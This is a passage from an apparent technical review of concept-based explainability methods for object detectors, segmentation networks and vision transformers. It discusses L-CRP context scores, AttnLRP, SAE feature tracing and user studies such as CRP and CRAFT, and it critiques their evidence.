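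The researchers also measured how much work an explanation leaves for the reader. One measure is the share of channels that make up 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. In the original invented network, the activations are 2, 1, 4 and 1, and it takes three of the four channels to reach 80%. The relevances are 4, 1, 0 and −1, and two channels are enough. The other measure is how much a channel's share of the attribution varies between objects of the same class. Lower is simpler for both:

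| Measure | Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels needed for 80% | LRP, gamma rule | 22.2% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| | Gradient | 32.5% | 42.6% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| | Maximum activation | 60.5% | 63.2% | 68.3% | 44.4% |
| Variation within a class | LRP, gamma rule | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| | Gradient | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| | Maximum activation | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

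LRP needs far fewer channels than activation does, but 17.8% of a 512-channel layer is still 91 channels, many more than anyone would look through to understand one box.

Activation varied least within a class on all four networks. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to channels responding whenever their feature is present, whether or not the network uses it. Neither measure tests faithfulness. A method that always gave all the relevance to the same arbitrary channel would get the best possible score on both.

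### How much of a concept lies outside the object

Because L-CRP locates each concept, and the test pictures come with the true boxes or masks, one can calculate how much of a concept's contribution comes from the background. The context score of concept $i$ is the share of its positive attribution that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ examples of a class:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)\,\bar m_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)}$$

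Here $a^+$ is the positive attribution at position $(p,q)$, and $\bar m$ is 1 outside the object and 0 inside it. For the first horse in the example, "vertical bar" has a context score of 1, because all its relevance lies on the hurdle, and "horse body" has a score of 0. With activations as the attribution instead, the score for "horse body" is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, because the second horse counts as background.

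The same thing happened with a YOLOv6 channel that responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a picture with several giraffes, the channel was active on all of them, so its activation map made the channel look like a background concept for any one giraffe. The L-CRP map was concentrated on the giraffe in the chosen box and was sharper than the channel's coarse grid.

Context scores have to be calculated separately for each class. Dreyer and colleagues found a YOLOv6 channel for wavy textures that responded to blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The texture is part of the object for birds, but part of the surroundings for boats.

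The definition has two limitations. A rectangle around a horse also contains some grass, and perhaps part of a hurdle, and the score counts these as part of the horse. Using masks instead of rectangles avoids this. The score also excludes negative attribution, so it would not reveal a background feature that made the network less likely to detect the object.

### Checking the context scores

If a concept depends on the background, changing the background should change its relevance. Dreyer and colleagues covered the backgrounds of 60 random detections with noise, grey or random colours, either completely or at half strength. They then calculated each concept's background sensitivity:

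$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|R_i(x_j) - R_i(\tilde x_j)|}{\max\{|R_i(x_j)|,\,|R_i(\tilde x_j)|\}}$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is the picture with the altered background. When the hurdle disappears, the relevance of "vertical bar" falls from 1 to 0, so its sensitivity is 1. "Horse body" stays at 4, so its sensitivity is 0. Both values match the context scores. On the real networks, the match was as follows:

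| Context score from | Correlation: UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the layer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation map | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The error is the root mean square difference between the context score and the sensitivity. L-CRP's correlation is at most 0.09 higher than activation's, but its error is less than half as large. This is possible because correlation ignores a constant shift. If three concepts have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and activation gives them context scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect but every score is 0.4 too high. Activation maps may therefore be good enough to find the concepts that depend most on the background, but not to measure how much they depend on it.

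However, the sensitivity measure is not independent of LRP. It tracks the change in a concept's LRP relevance, not the change in the detector's score. The researchers also used LRP to choose which concepts and detections to test. If LRP assigned a concept too much relevance for something in the background, the concept's context score and sensitivity could both be too high, and the two would agree. The activation-based score is also judged against this measure, which is built from the method it is being compared with.

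The published version adds a comparison with Grad-CAM, whose context scores had a correlation of 0.25 with sensitivity, compared with 0.69 for L-CRP and 0.65 for activation. However, Grad-CAM was the best method for ranking the concepts of DeepLabV3+, so a method can identify which concepts matter without locating them well.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measures dependence on context without using relevance. The researchers took photographs with a single labelled object, replaced the background with a natural scene containing no detectable objects, and counted how often five detectors missed the object. Misses rose by between 90% (for Deformable DETR) and 227% (for Faster R-CNN). These increases are relative, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a rise of 227%. Pasting an object into a new scene could itself cause some misses,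 but the researchers report a similar pattern in unaltered photographs.

This is strong evidence that detectors rely on context, though it doesn't identify which part of the background mattered. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that only a minority of the missed objects had boxes with low confidence. The detectors seemed to propose fewer usable boxes. This points to a limit of L-CRP, which needs a box to start from. It can explain a detection that depended on context more easily than a missed detection caused by a lack of context.

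### Later work on detectors and segmenters

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletion test on drone pictures of a flood, using PIDNet to segment floodwater and a version of YOLOv6 to detect cars. Ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than ranking them at random, while LRP's epsilon rule, the gradient and Grad-CAM all did well. These results agree with the earlier ones but are not fully independent, since most of the team works at the Fraunhofer institute where L-CRP originated.

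PIDNet also shows how a new design can require LRP users to choose how to assign relevance. Some of its layers multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If the signal is 4 and the gate is 0.5, the output is 2 and the signal gets all of the output's relevance. But if something in the background had set the gate to 0.5, the explanation would leave out that influence.

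The same study uses concepts to flag suspicious detections. It records the relevance of every channel for each car in the training set and groups cars with similar values into four clusters: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The method then compares each new detection with the nearest cluster. In one picture, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. The concept "white vehicle side windows" had much more relevance than in a typical white car, so the method marked the detection as unusual. A heatmap on the window would not have revealed this imbalance. This is a single example, and the study doesn't report how many wrong detections the method catches or how many correct ones it flags.

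*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) instead begins with named concepts. The method learns a direction for a concept such as "wheel" from labelled pictures, then keeps only the relevance that lies along this direction during LRP's backward pass. The user can start that pass from everything the detector responded to, from several objects or from one detection. The user doesn't have to name channels afterwards, but because the method discards some relevance, what remains no longer adds up to the original score.

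Motzkus and colleagues also found that their directions captured only part of the concepts they were named after. Images in which "wheel" received a similar share of the relevance tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. A low share for "wheel" may therefore mean that the detector ignored the wheel, or only that the wheel looked unlike the ones that dominated the learned direction.

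*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) separates each object from its background before explaining a prediction. For each object in an aerial picture, the method takes one crop of the bounding box and another ten times as wide and high. Some of its 73 concepts describe the object's shape and colour, and the rest describe surroundings such as sea or road. This makes it obvious which evidence comes from the surroundings, but the explanation can't include a background feature that isn't among the concepts.

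### Surfboards, frisbees and dogs

Dreyer and colleagues found that some of the background concepts for "person" in YOLOv6 concerned kites, horses, beaches and surfboards. Motzkus and colleagues similarly found that, in another detector, SSD, surfboards, skis and stop signs received positive relevance for detections of a person. They did not remove these objects to see whether the detector still found the person.

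Dreyer and colleagues tested such links by switching off three background channels out of the 512 in one YOLOv6 layer. Switching off "person" channels lowered the scores of surfboards more than switching off "surfboard" channels lowered the scores of people. Without the "person" channels, the detector missed the surfboard entirely in some pictures. This is probably because, in the training data, people appear in 97% of the pictures with surfboards, but surfboards appear in only 5% of the pictures with people. A person is therefore a good clue to a surfboard, but a detector that relied on surfboards to find people would usually fail.

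In the clearest case, a photograph of a frisbee and a dog, L-CRP indicated that YOLOv6 relied on dog features in the background to detect the frisbee. When the researchers removed the dog and used software to fill the gap, the detector missed the frisbee. An ordinary heatmap might also have highlighted the dog, but it would not have linked the detection to channels that the researchers could switch off.

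Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee's score by about 6% in pictures that also contained a dog, and made no significant difference in pictures without one. The second result is weak evidence because, if the channels respond to dogs, they are already close to zero when there is no dog, and switching them off changes almost nothing. A better control would leave the dog in the picture and switch off three other channels that are just as active but have little relevance for the frisbee.

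A fall of 6% also seems small compared with a missed detection. Removing the dog from the photograph may have had a larger effect because it took away every trace of the dog, including whatever other channels had picked up. But the edit may have disturbed the area around the frisbee. Erasing a patch of grass of the same size, at the same distance from the frisbee, would help distinguish these explanations.

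## Locating concepts in vision transformers

The detectors and segmenters that Dreyer and colleagues explained are convolutional, so an activation at one position mostly reflects the part of the picture around it. Many newer models are vision transformers, which can mix information from the whole picture in every layer. A concept may then be active at a position far from the evidence for it.

### Patches, tokens and self-attention

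A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. *Head-CRP*, an undated set of slides on adapting CRP to these models, uses a small version with 12 layers that cuts a picture 224 pixels wide into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network also has a class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes the class scores from that token's final state.

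Each layer first moves information between tokens, a step called self-attention, and then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token instead of replacing it, so the old content also travels on unchanged along a skip path. Self-attention runs in several parallel heads, six per layer in this model. In each head, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The better token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, the more of token $j$'s value it receives:

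$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d_h$ is the length of each query and key vector, and $v_j$ is token $j$'s value. The softmax makes each token's attention weights $A_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to 1. The formula has no limit on distance, so a token can receive as much from the far corner of the picture as from the patch beside it.

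Suppose the horse, the hurdle and the rider each fill one patch, and only the hurdle's value contains anything about vertical bars, with a strength of 2. The attention weights on the hurdle are 0.05 for the horse token, 0.1 for the hurdle token and 0.3 for the rider token. A "vertical bar" feature that reads this head's output then has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6:

| | Horse | Hurdle | Rider |
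|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of "vertical bar" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rider token's attention weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value for "vertical bar" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the rider token's activation | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The activation map is brightest on the rider, and the rider token's attention is strongest on the horse, but all the evidence is on the hurdle.

Mixing between patches builds up over the layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that responds only if the corner fits inside one patch. The paper also reports features that respond to position, which cover particular rows, columns or patches in early layers and become more diffuse in deeper layers.

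### Why attention weights are not relevance

Attention weights are easy to extract and display as a heatmap, but they don't measure how much each token contributes. In the example, the horse has 60% of the rider token's attention but contributes nothing because its value is zero. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) add in *AttnLRP* that the weights don't depend on the class being explained and leave out everything the network does outside the attention step.

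Attention rollout is meant to cover the whole network. It averages the heads in each layer, allows for the skip path and multiplies the results together across layers, but it still doesn't use the class. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) compared each method's map for the predicted class with its map for the runner-up. They define class sensitivity as $1 - \rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation of the two maps. This formula can't give a value below 0.5, but all their reported values are lower than that, so they presumably used $(1-\rho)/2$, which is 0 for identical maps. Rollout scored 0.000 on all four sizes of transformer they tested.

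The paper's own method, DAP, scored between 0.25 and 0.39 for class sensitivity. It calculates a Grad-CAM score for each token and strengthens the attention links between high-scoring tokens before multiplying the layers together. On the largest transformer, it also beat four attention-based methods on insertion (0.798 against 0.751 for the next best) and deletion (0.398 against 0.436, where lower is better). On the smallest, it had its highest class sensitivity but came last on both insertion and deletion. High class sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show that a method explains predictions well. Even random maps, drawn separately for each class, would score about 0.5.

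Another 2026 heatmap method, GradSkip, gives more weight to heads that have large gradients or concentrate their attention on few tokens. It also divides relevance between attention and the skip path. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) report leading faithfulness scores with less than a fourteenth of the computation of the best existing methods. The formula for dividing relevance, which compares the gradient-weighted size of a block's output with that of its input, is questionable. If attention added nothing, the output would equal the input, but half the relevance would still go through attention.

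DAP and GradSkip both produce a single heatmap for a prediction, so they don't separate the concepts that share a region.

### Carrying relevance through attention

AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers. It approximates each operation by a straight line near the actual input and shares out relevance in proportion to slope times input:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = J_{ji}\, x_i\, \frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}$$

$f_j(x)$ is output $j$, and $J_{ji}$ is its slope with respect to input $i$. A bias term makes up the part of the output that the inputs don't account for.

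Attention is awkward because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture. The hurdle's contribution to the rider token is a weight of 0.3 times a value of 2, or 0.6. The slope is 2 with respect to the weight and 0.3 with respect to the value, so each gets a share of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The shares add up to 1.2, twice the output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues note that earlier versions of LRP for transformers broke conservation at this step. Halving both shares makes them add up to the output again.

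The weight's 0.3 then has to pass back through the softmax. If $x_i$ is the match score for patch $i$, $s_i$ its attention weight and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ the relevance of that weight, the formula gives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

The term in brackets is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the hurdle, −0.18 for the horse and −0.03 for the rider. The horse's term is negative because a better match with the horse would take attention away from the hurdle.

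Some versions of LRP send no relevance through the softmax. *Head-CRP*, for example, discards the queries and keys, so the hurdle's value would receive the full 0.6. This shows which information reached the rider token but not why that token attended to it. Heydari and colleagues similarly assigned no relevance to PIDNet's gates.

The other steps are simpler. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out the rule that relevance passes unchanged through activation functions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows how to write the whole calculation as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so one backward pass is enough. That pass also yields a relevance for every hidden unit, according to the documentation for LXT, the software library for AttnLRP. CRP needs these values to rank concepts.

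*Head-CRP* reports that with the plain epsilon rule and a very small epsilon, relevance grew by a factor of about 2,700 in a single layer, because many of the totals the rule divides by are close to zero. Raising epsilon to 0.1 kept the growth below a factor of 1.4 per layer. The slides recommend multiplying activations by gradients instead, but they don't test AttnLRP's rules. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on vision transformers and several language models. Researchers at Seoul National University, who were not part of that group, compared AttnLRP with three other methods and found some support for this.

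### Where a feature fires and what made it fire

In the Seoul study, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) examined the large vision transformer CLIP ViT-L/14. For each layer, they trained a Matryoshka SAE, a sparse autoencoder that learns nested sets of features from coarse to fine, on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They found some features whose most active patches were scattered over the picture and had nothing obvious in common.

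The CaFE method explains a feature's activation instead of a class score. It starts from the activation on one token and passes relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. The resulting map is called the feature's effective receptive field.

In one picture, a feature named "despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, while its traced map highlighted spilled pills. According to the paper, this feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the activation map might have dismissed the feature as noise. But the traced map shows what contributed in the pictures examined, and doesn't prove that the pills and the face are both necessary. Testing that would require pictures with only the pills and pictures with only the face.

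The researchers tested the maps more generally with insertion tests that tracked the feature's activation instead of the prediction. Ranking patches by traced relevance worked better than ranking them by the feature's activation, and it helped slightly even for features that were active in the right place. AttnLRP did better than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, an approximate version of SHAP. The paper charts these results without stating the areas under the curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

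The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer and flagged features as displaced if their most active patches didn't match the traced map. Displaced features were rare before layer 9, and all of those belonged to the class token. They became much more common in later layers, peaking at about 14% in layer 22.

That percentage is rough. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, a count of 14 would be compatible with a true share of about 9% to 22%. They may not be representative, because the first features in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be the coarsest. The researchers made the judgements themselves and acknowledge that these were subjective. An error in AttnLRP could also make a feature look displaced when it wasn't. The rise with depth is more convincing than the exact figure because it fits how self-attention works and how position features spread out in deeper layers.

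If the estimate is about right, most features are still active near their evidence, so an activation map is a reasonable first guess. Such maps are riskiest in late layers, which many people choose because the concepts there are easier to name. *CFM* (2026), for example, locates concepts by where SAE features are active on CLIP's final patch tokens, although it describes these patch features as noisy.

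### From one feature to a wider framework

The same three researchers built CaFE into a larger framework in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). Its basic unit is a token's list of activations paired with a map of the pixels they are attributed to, called the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). The paper changes what CaFE stands for from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation" and describes the maps as attributional evidence. This wording is more accurate because the maps are calculated by tracing through the network, not by changing the picture and observing the result.

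One new example is a feature in layer 22 that the researchers call "three". Its most active patches seem arbitrary, but the traced maps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The digit makes "three" a more plausible name than "group of objects". Pictures with two or four objects would be a better test.

The framework can also explain features of the class token, which have no activation map because the token does not correspond to any location in the image. For a feature named "green image", the traced map covered green areas throughout the scene.

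The framework also links concepts in successive layers, much like CRP's concept composition graph. Kim and colleagues tested these links on the convolutional ResNet-50, using clustering instead of the SAE. In most of the layers they compared, the SAE's reconstruction error was larger than the activations themselves, so replacing the activations with zeros would have been more accurate. The insertion tests on the transformer use the same model and SAE set-up as the 2025 study, so they don't independently confirm it.

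Even a correct location can leave a feature's meaning unclear. Two features may depend on the same patches of a bird's wing, with one responding to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show the difference by strengthening or weakening a feature and turning the altered tokens back into a picture. They asked a language model to predict which of two new pictures would activate a feature more. On bird pictures with one transformer, it was right 73.0% of the time when given strongly and weakly activating examples, and 74.8% when also given the altered pictures. Adding the altered pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by 0.7 in the other. Adding the weakly activating examples had produced larger gains, of 1.7 to 6.9 points.

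### From a feature to the class score

CaFE traces an activation back to the picture but doesn't follow it forward to the prediction. As with the invented network's "person" channel, a feature can have a clear cause in the picture and no effect on "horse". Explaining a prediction therefore also requires the feature's relevance to the class score. One way to estimate it is

$$R_k = \sum_p z_{p,k}\,(w_k \cdot g_p)$$

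where $z_{p,k}$ is feature $k$'s activation on token $p$, $w_k$ is the feature's direction, and $g_p$ is the slope of the class score with respect to the token. Suppose the product $w_k \cdot g_p$ is 1 on all three tokens of the example. "Vertical bar" then has a relevance of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9. Plotting this where the feature is active would put two thirds of it on the rider. Tracing it back through the values would put all of it on the hurdle, which is what a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know.

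The study of residual replacement models calculates a similar score for SAE features in every layer, using corrected gradients and each activation's difference from its typical value. It then tests how much of the class score remains when the model keeps only the selected features. Averaged over different numbers of features, 94.1% of the score remained for a transformer trained on labelled images, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. With single units instead of SAE features, the figures were 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%. This is strong evidence that SAE features can account for a prediction, but the method averages each feature over all tokens, so the explanation doesn't show where in the image each feature appears.

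*Head-CRP* instead treats each attention head as a concept, which gives 12 × 6 = 72 concepts. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already scored heads by relevance in translation models. *Head-CRP* scores each head by multiplying its activations by their gradients, then colours the picture by how much attention the class token gives each patch in that head.

This approach has the same problems as attention weights. The patch tokens may already contain information from other parts of the image, and a patch can get a lot of attention while contributing nothing. Each head also has only one score for the whole image, so its basic map can't show evidence for the class in one region and against it in another. The slides include variants that take the values into account but report no test of whether any of the maps are faithful or a head corresponds to one recognisable concept.

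Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) combined tracing with an intervention in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, a study of gorillas. They examined a transformer trained to recognise individual animals and learned a direction that separates females from males. For one picture that the direction correctly classified as female, an AttnLRP heatmap highlighted the gorilla's face and body, as well as the infant she was nursing. Adding the direction to every token, or subtracting it, often switched the model's closest matches from one sex to the other, so the direction affects the output. But because the intervention changes every token at once, it doesn't show that the infant influenced any match.

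### Is the problem still open?

Elisha and colleagues restrict ConEx's localised explanations to convolutional networks. They call localised concept explanation for transformers "an open challenge", because a transformer's tokens don't reliably correspond to places in the picture. For transformers, ConEx explains only which concepts matter to a class in general. It builds each concept's direction by averaging the intermediate-layer tokens that overlap examples of the concept. Even in that layer, a token over a beak may contain information about the rest of the bird.

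*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) presents its method, PACE, as the first general way to explain a vision transformer's predictions through visual concepts. PACE uses the transformer's hidden states and attention weights, and the user must choose the number of concepts in advance.

The obstacle that Elisha and colleagues describe no longer looks fundamental. AttnLRP can measure how much a hidden unit contributed to a prediction, and CaFE can trace a feature's activation to the image patches that produced it without assuming that each token still represents its original location. Together they could provide the transformer equivalent of CRP's concept-conditional heatmaps, but the combination still needs a thorough test. CaFE's insertion tests measure how well a feature's activation is recovered rather than the class score, and the tests of residual replacement models measure the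 class score without considering location. A convincing study would remove the patches that a concept's map highlights and check whether both the feature's activation and the class score fall by about as much as the explanation predicts.

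## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An explanation can match a model well without teaching the reader anything. User studies of explanations measure three different outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they understand its concepts, and whether they can predict or correct the model.

In the invented network, a person can easily achieve one of these outcomes without the others. Someone might understand the "person" channel well enough to point to every rider in new pictures. If they assumed that riders count towards "horse", they would still make wrong predictions, because the channel's weight for "horse" is zero. Someone else might notice that hurdles raise the score without being able to name the "vertical bar" channel, and correctly predict what happens when a hurdle disappears. Both might prefer a simple heatmap to a list of four signed numbers.

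*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used mock-ups to compare heatmaps, concepts and prototypes (typical example pictures). In one version, hovering over a concept marked its location on the picture with a dot. Mock-ups gave the researchers close control over what people saw, which is useful for studying how people respond to a format but less useful for studying whether they understand a real model. *VisionLogic* (2025) tests that understanding by having participants study pictures with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output for pictures without explanations. A control group never sees the explanations.

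### Spotting the influence of a black border

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people notice when a model relies on an irrelevant feature. They fine-tuned two copies of the classifier VGG-16, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction.

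The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five methods. Four groups saw heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM or LRP. The fifth saw CRP's concept-conditional heatmaps along with reference images chosen by relevance. The best heatmap method was Grad-CAM and the worst was Integrated Gradients:

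| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. CRP's accuracy was significantly higher than that of every heatmap method.

All five groups found it easier to notice the border's influence than to rule it out. Even with CRP, people blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. This would be a serious problem if the influence were rare. Suppose the border affected 10 predictions out of 100. At the study's rates, CRP users would flag about 9 of those 10, but also about 25 of the other 90. Only about a quarter of their flags would be correct, compared with about 15% for Grad-CAM users.

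The result for Integrated Gradients may reflect its baseline more than heatmaps in general. If the study used the common black baseline, the map could not have highlighted the border, just as it could not highlight a black horse's coat, so chance-level performance would be expected. Grad-CAM is therefore the fairer comparison.

Participants' confidence and clarity ratings were poor guides to how well they performed. The Integrated Gradients group reported the highest confidence, about 77%, although its answers were barely better than guessing. The CRP group came next with about 76%. Participants rated the fine-grained maps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest. They rated CRP, the most useful method, as the least clear, perhaps because it gave them much more to take in.

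The study is good evidence that CRP with reference images can help non-experts check for a known problem. All participants knew about the border in advance, which makes the task much easier than finding a shortcut nobody suspects. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and note that participants may have differed in technical training.

It is less clear which part of CRP helped. The CRP group saw separate maps for several concepts and a set of reference images, while the other groups saw one map each. No group saw the same kind of material with activation used instead of relevance to rank the concepts, make the maps and choose the reference images. Such a group might have done just as well, since a row of reference images with dark edges would be a strong hint however they were chosen. The comparison supports showing concepts with examples over showing a single heatmap, but it doesn't show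 that relevance is better than activation for this purpose.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the statistics. The researchers report choosing 25 participants per group so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. This is normal if they set the number before collecting the data, but if they chose it after looking at the results, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The reported margins of error for the rates, between 2.4 and 3.8 points, match what about 175 independent answers would give, or seven per participant. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the true margins are probably wider.

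### Learning to predict the model

Predicting a model's answers on new pictures is a broader test than looking for one known feature. Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and two colleagues published a benchmark for this in 2021, and Fel and colleagues later used it to test CRAFT. Participants study a small set of pictures, together with the model's prediction and an explanation for each, and try to work out the rules the model follows. They then predict its answers for pictures they haven't seen. The benchmark averages their accuracy over three sessions and compares it with that of people who trained without explanations:

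$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations}}{\text{average accuracy without explanations}}$$

A utility of 1.0 means that the explanations made no difference, and a lower value means that people did worse with them.

The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, participants have to discover a bias in a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves. The second uses pictures of leaves from palaeobotany, where the model's visual strategy is hard for untrained people to work out. The third is about understanding why a model makes mistakes when it distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes. Some of the results were:

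| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with location | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT was clearly the most useful method on the first task. People averaged 61.6% accuracy without explanations and 94.5% with CRAFT, which gives a utility of 1.53 (94.5 ÷ 61.6). Perfect accuracy would give the highest possible utility, 1.62.

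On the leaves task, people without explanations averaged 75.2%, so the utility could not exceed 1.33. CRAFT scored 1.15, 0.02 ahead of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. A control scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The leaves result shows that CRAFT's explanations helped, but it is weak evidence that they helped more than a good heatmap.

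When people had to choose between two species of fox, no method did better than having no explanation. People who had studied CRAFT's explanations were right 52.2% of the time, compared with 59.9% for people without explanations. Perhaps the explanations distracted them from differences they would otherwise have noticed in the pictures. Results were similar for most heatmaps, and ACE did worst.

In his thesis, Fel considers two reasons why heatmaps help so little in complex cases: they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there, and the model's reasoning may be too unlike a person's for any such map to explain it. CRAFT was meant to fix the first problem. Its success with huskies and wolves suggests that knowing what the model detects does help, but its failure with foxes suggests that this isn't always enough.

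There are two reasons for caution about the comparison between CRAFT and the heatmaps. First, Fel and colleagues seem to have added the three concept conditions after the original benchmark, so the newer participants may have differed from the earlier ones. The original benchmark had 1,150 participants in eight conditions, which matches the six heatmap methods in the full results plus the baseline and the control. Second, several researchers, including Fel and Colin, worked on both the benchmark and CRAFT. It is reassuring that they published the poor results on foxes, but an independent replication would be better.

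### How much does location add?

The concepts-only condition makes it possible to estimate what location contributed. People in this condition saw the concepts for a class but not the maps showing where each one appeared in a picture. Since CRAFT's maps were made with Grad-CAM, the Grad-CAM group can stand in for people who saw location without concepts. For huskies and wolves, the average accuracies were:

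| | Without location | With location |
|---|---|---|
| Without concepts | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| With concepts | 84.8% | 94.5% |

Showing location raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points for people who weren't shown concepts, but only about 10 for people who were. The two kinds of information probably overlapped, so either could reveal much of the model's bias. An accuracy of 85% also left little room for improvement. Location raised the utility score from 1.38 to 1.53, a little under 30% of CRAFT's total gain over no explanation.

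Location made almost no difference on the other tasks. Utility rose from 1.12 to 1.15 on leaves and fell from 0.88 to 0.87 on foxes. On leaves, the group with location was ahead in the first session (86.2% against 78.8%), but the concepts-only group was ahead by the third (89.4% against 85.5%). Location may help people learn faster and matter less once they have seen enough examples, though the difference between sessions could also be noise.

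These estimates are rough because the table isn't a perfect two-by-two experiment. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap explains the class score, while CRAFT's maps explain the presence of each concept. CRAFT's maps also show which of the class's concepts are in a picture, so people may benefit partly from knowing what is present rather than where it is.

*FaCT* (2025), which introduces a way to trace a network's decisions through its concepts, tested location more directly. The researchers wrote two versions of a question about each of 200 concepts. Both showed the ten pictures that activated the concept most strongly, but only one highlighted the parts responsible. No participant saw both versions for the same concept, so nobody could reuse an earlier answer.

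The study had 38 participants in ten groups, so each version of a concept received only about four ratings. That is too few to judge how highlighting affected any single concept. The ratings also measure whether people found a concept interpretable, not whether they could use it to predict the model's behaviour.

### Recognising and naming concepts

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's concepts make sense to people in a separate pair of experiments. The participants were 36 machine learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision. In the first experiment, they saw five crops from pictures of the same class, four showing one concept and the fifth showing another, and had to find the odd one out. Experts were right 70.2% of the time and the others 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing, so most concepts were coherent enough for people to see what the crops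 had in common.

The experiment also tested CRAFT's method of splitting a confusing concept using an earlier layer. Accuracy rose to 74.8% for experts and 67.0% for non-experts, although only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant. In the other experiment, participants chose whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one, and both groups chose the narrower one about 75% of the time. This is unsurprising because a narrower group usually contains pictures more like the crop. Neither experiment tested whether splitting concepts helps people predict the model's output.

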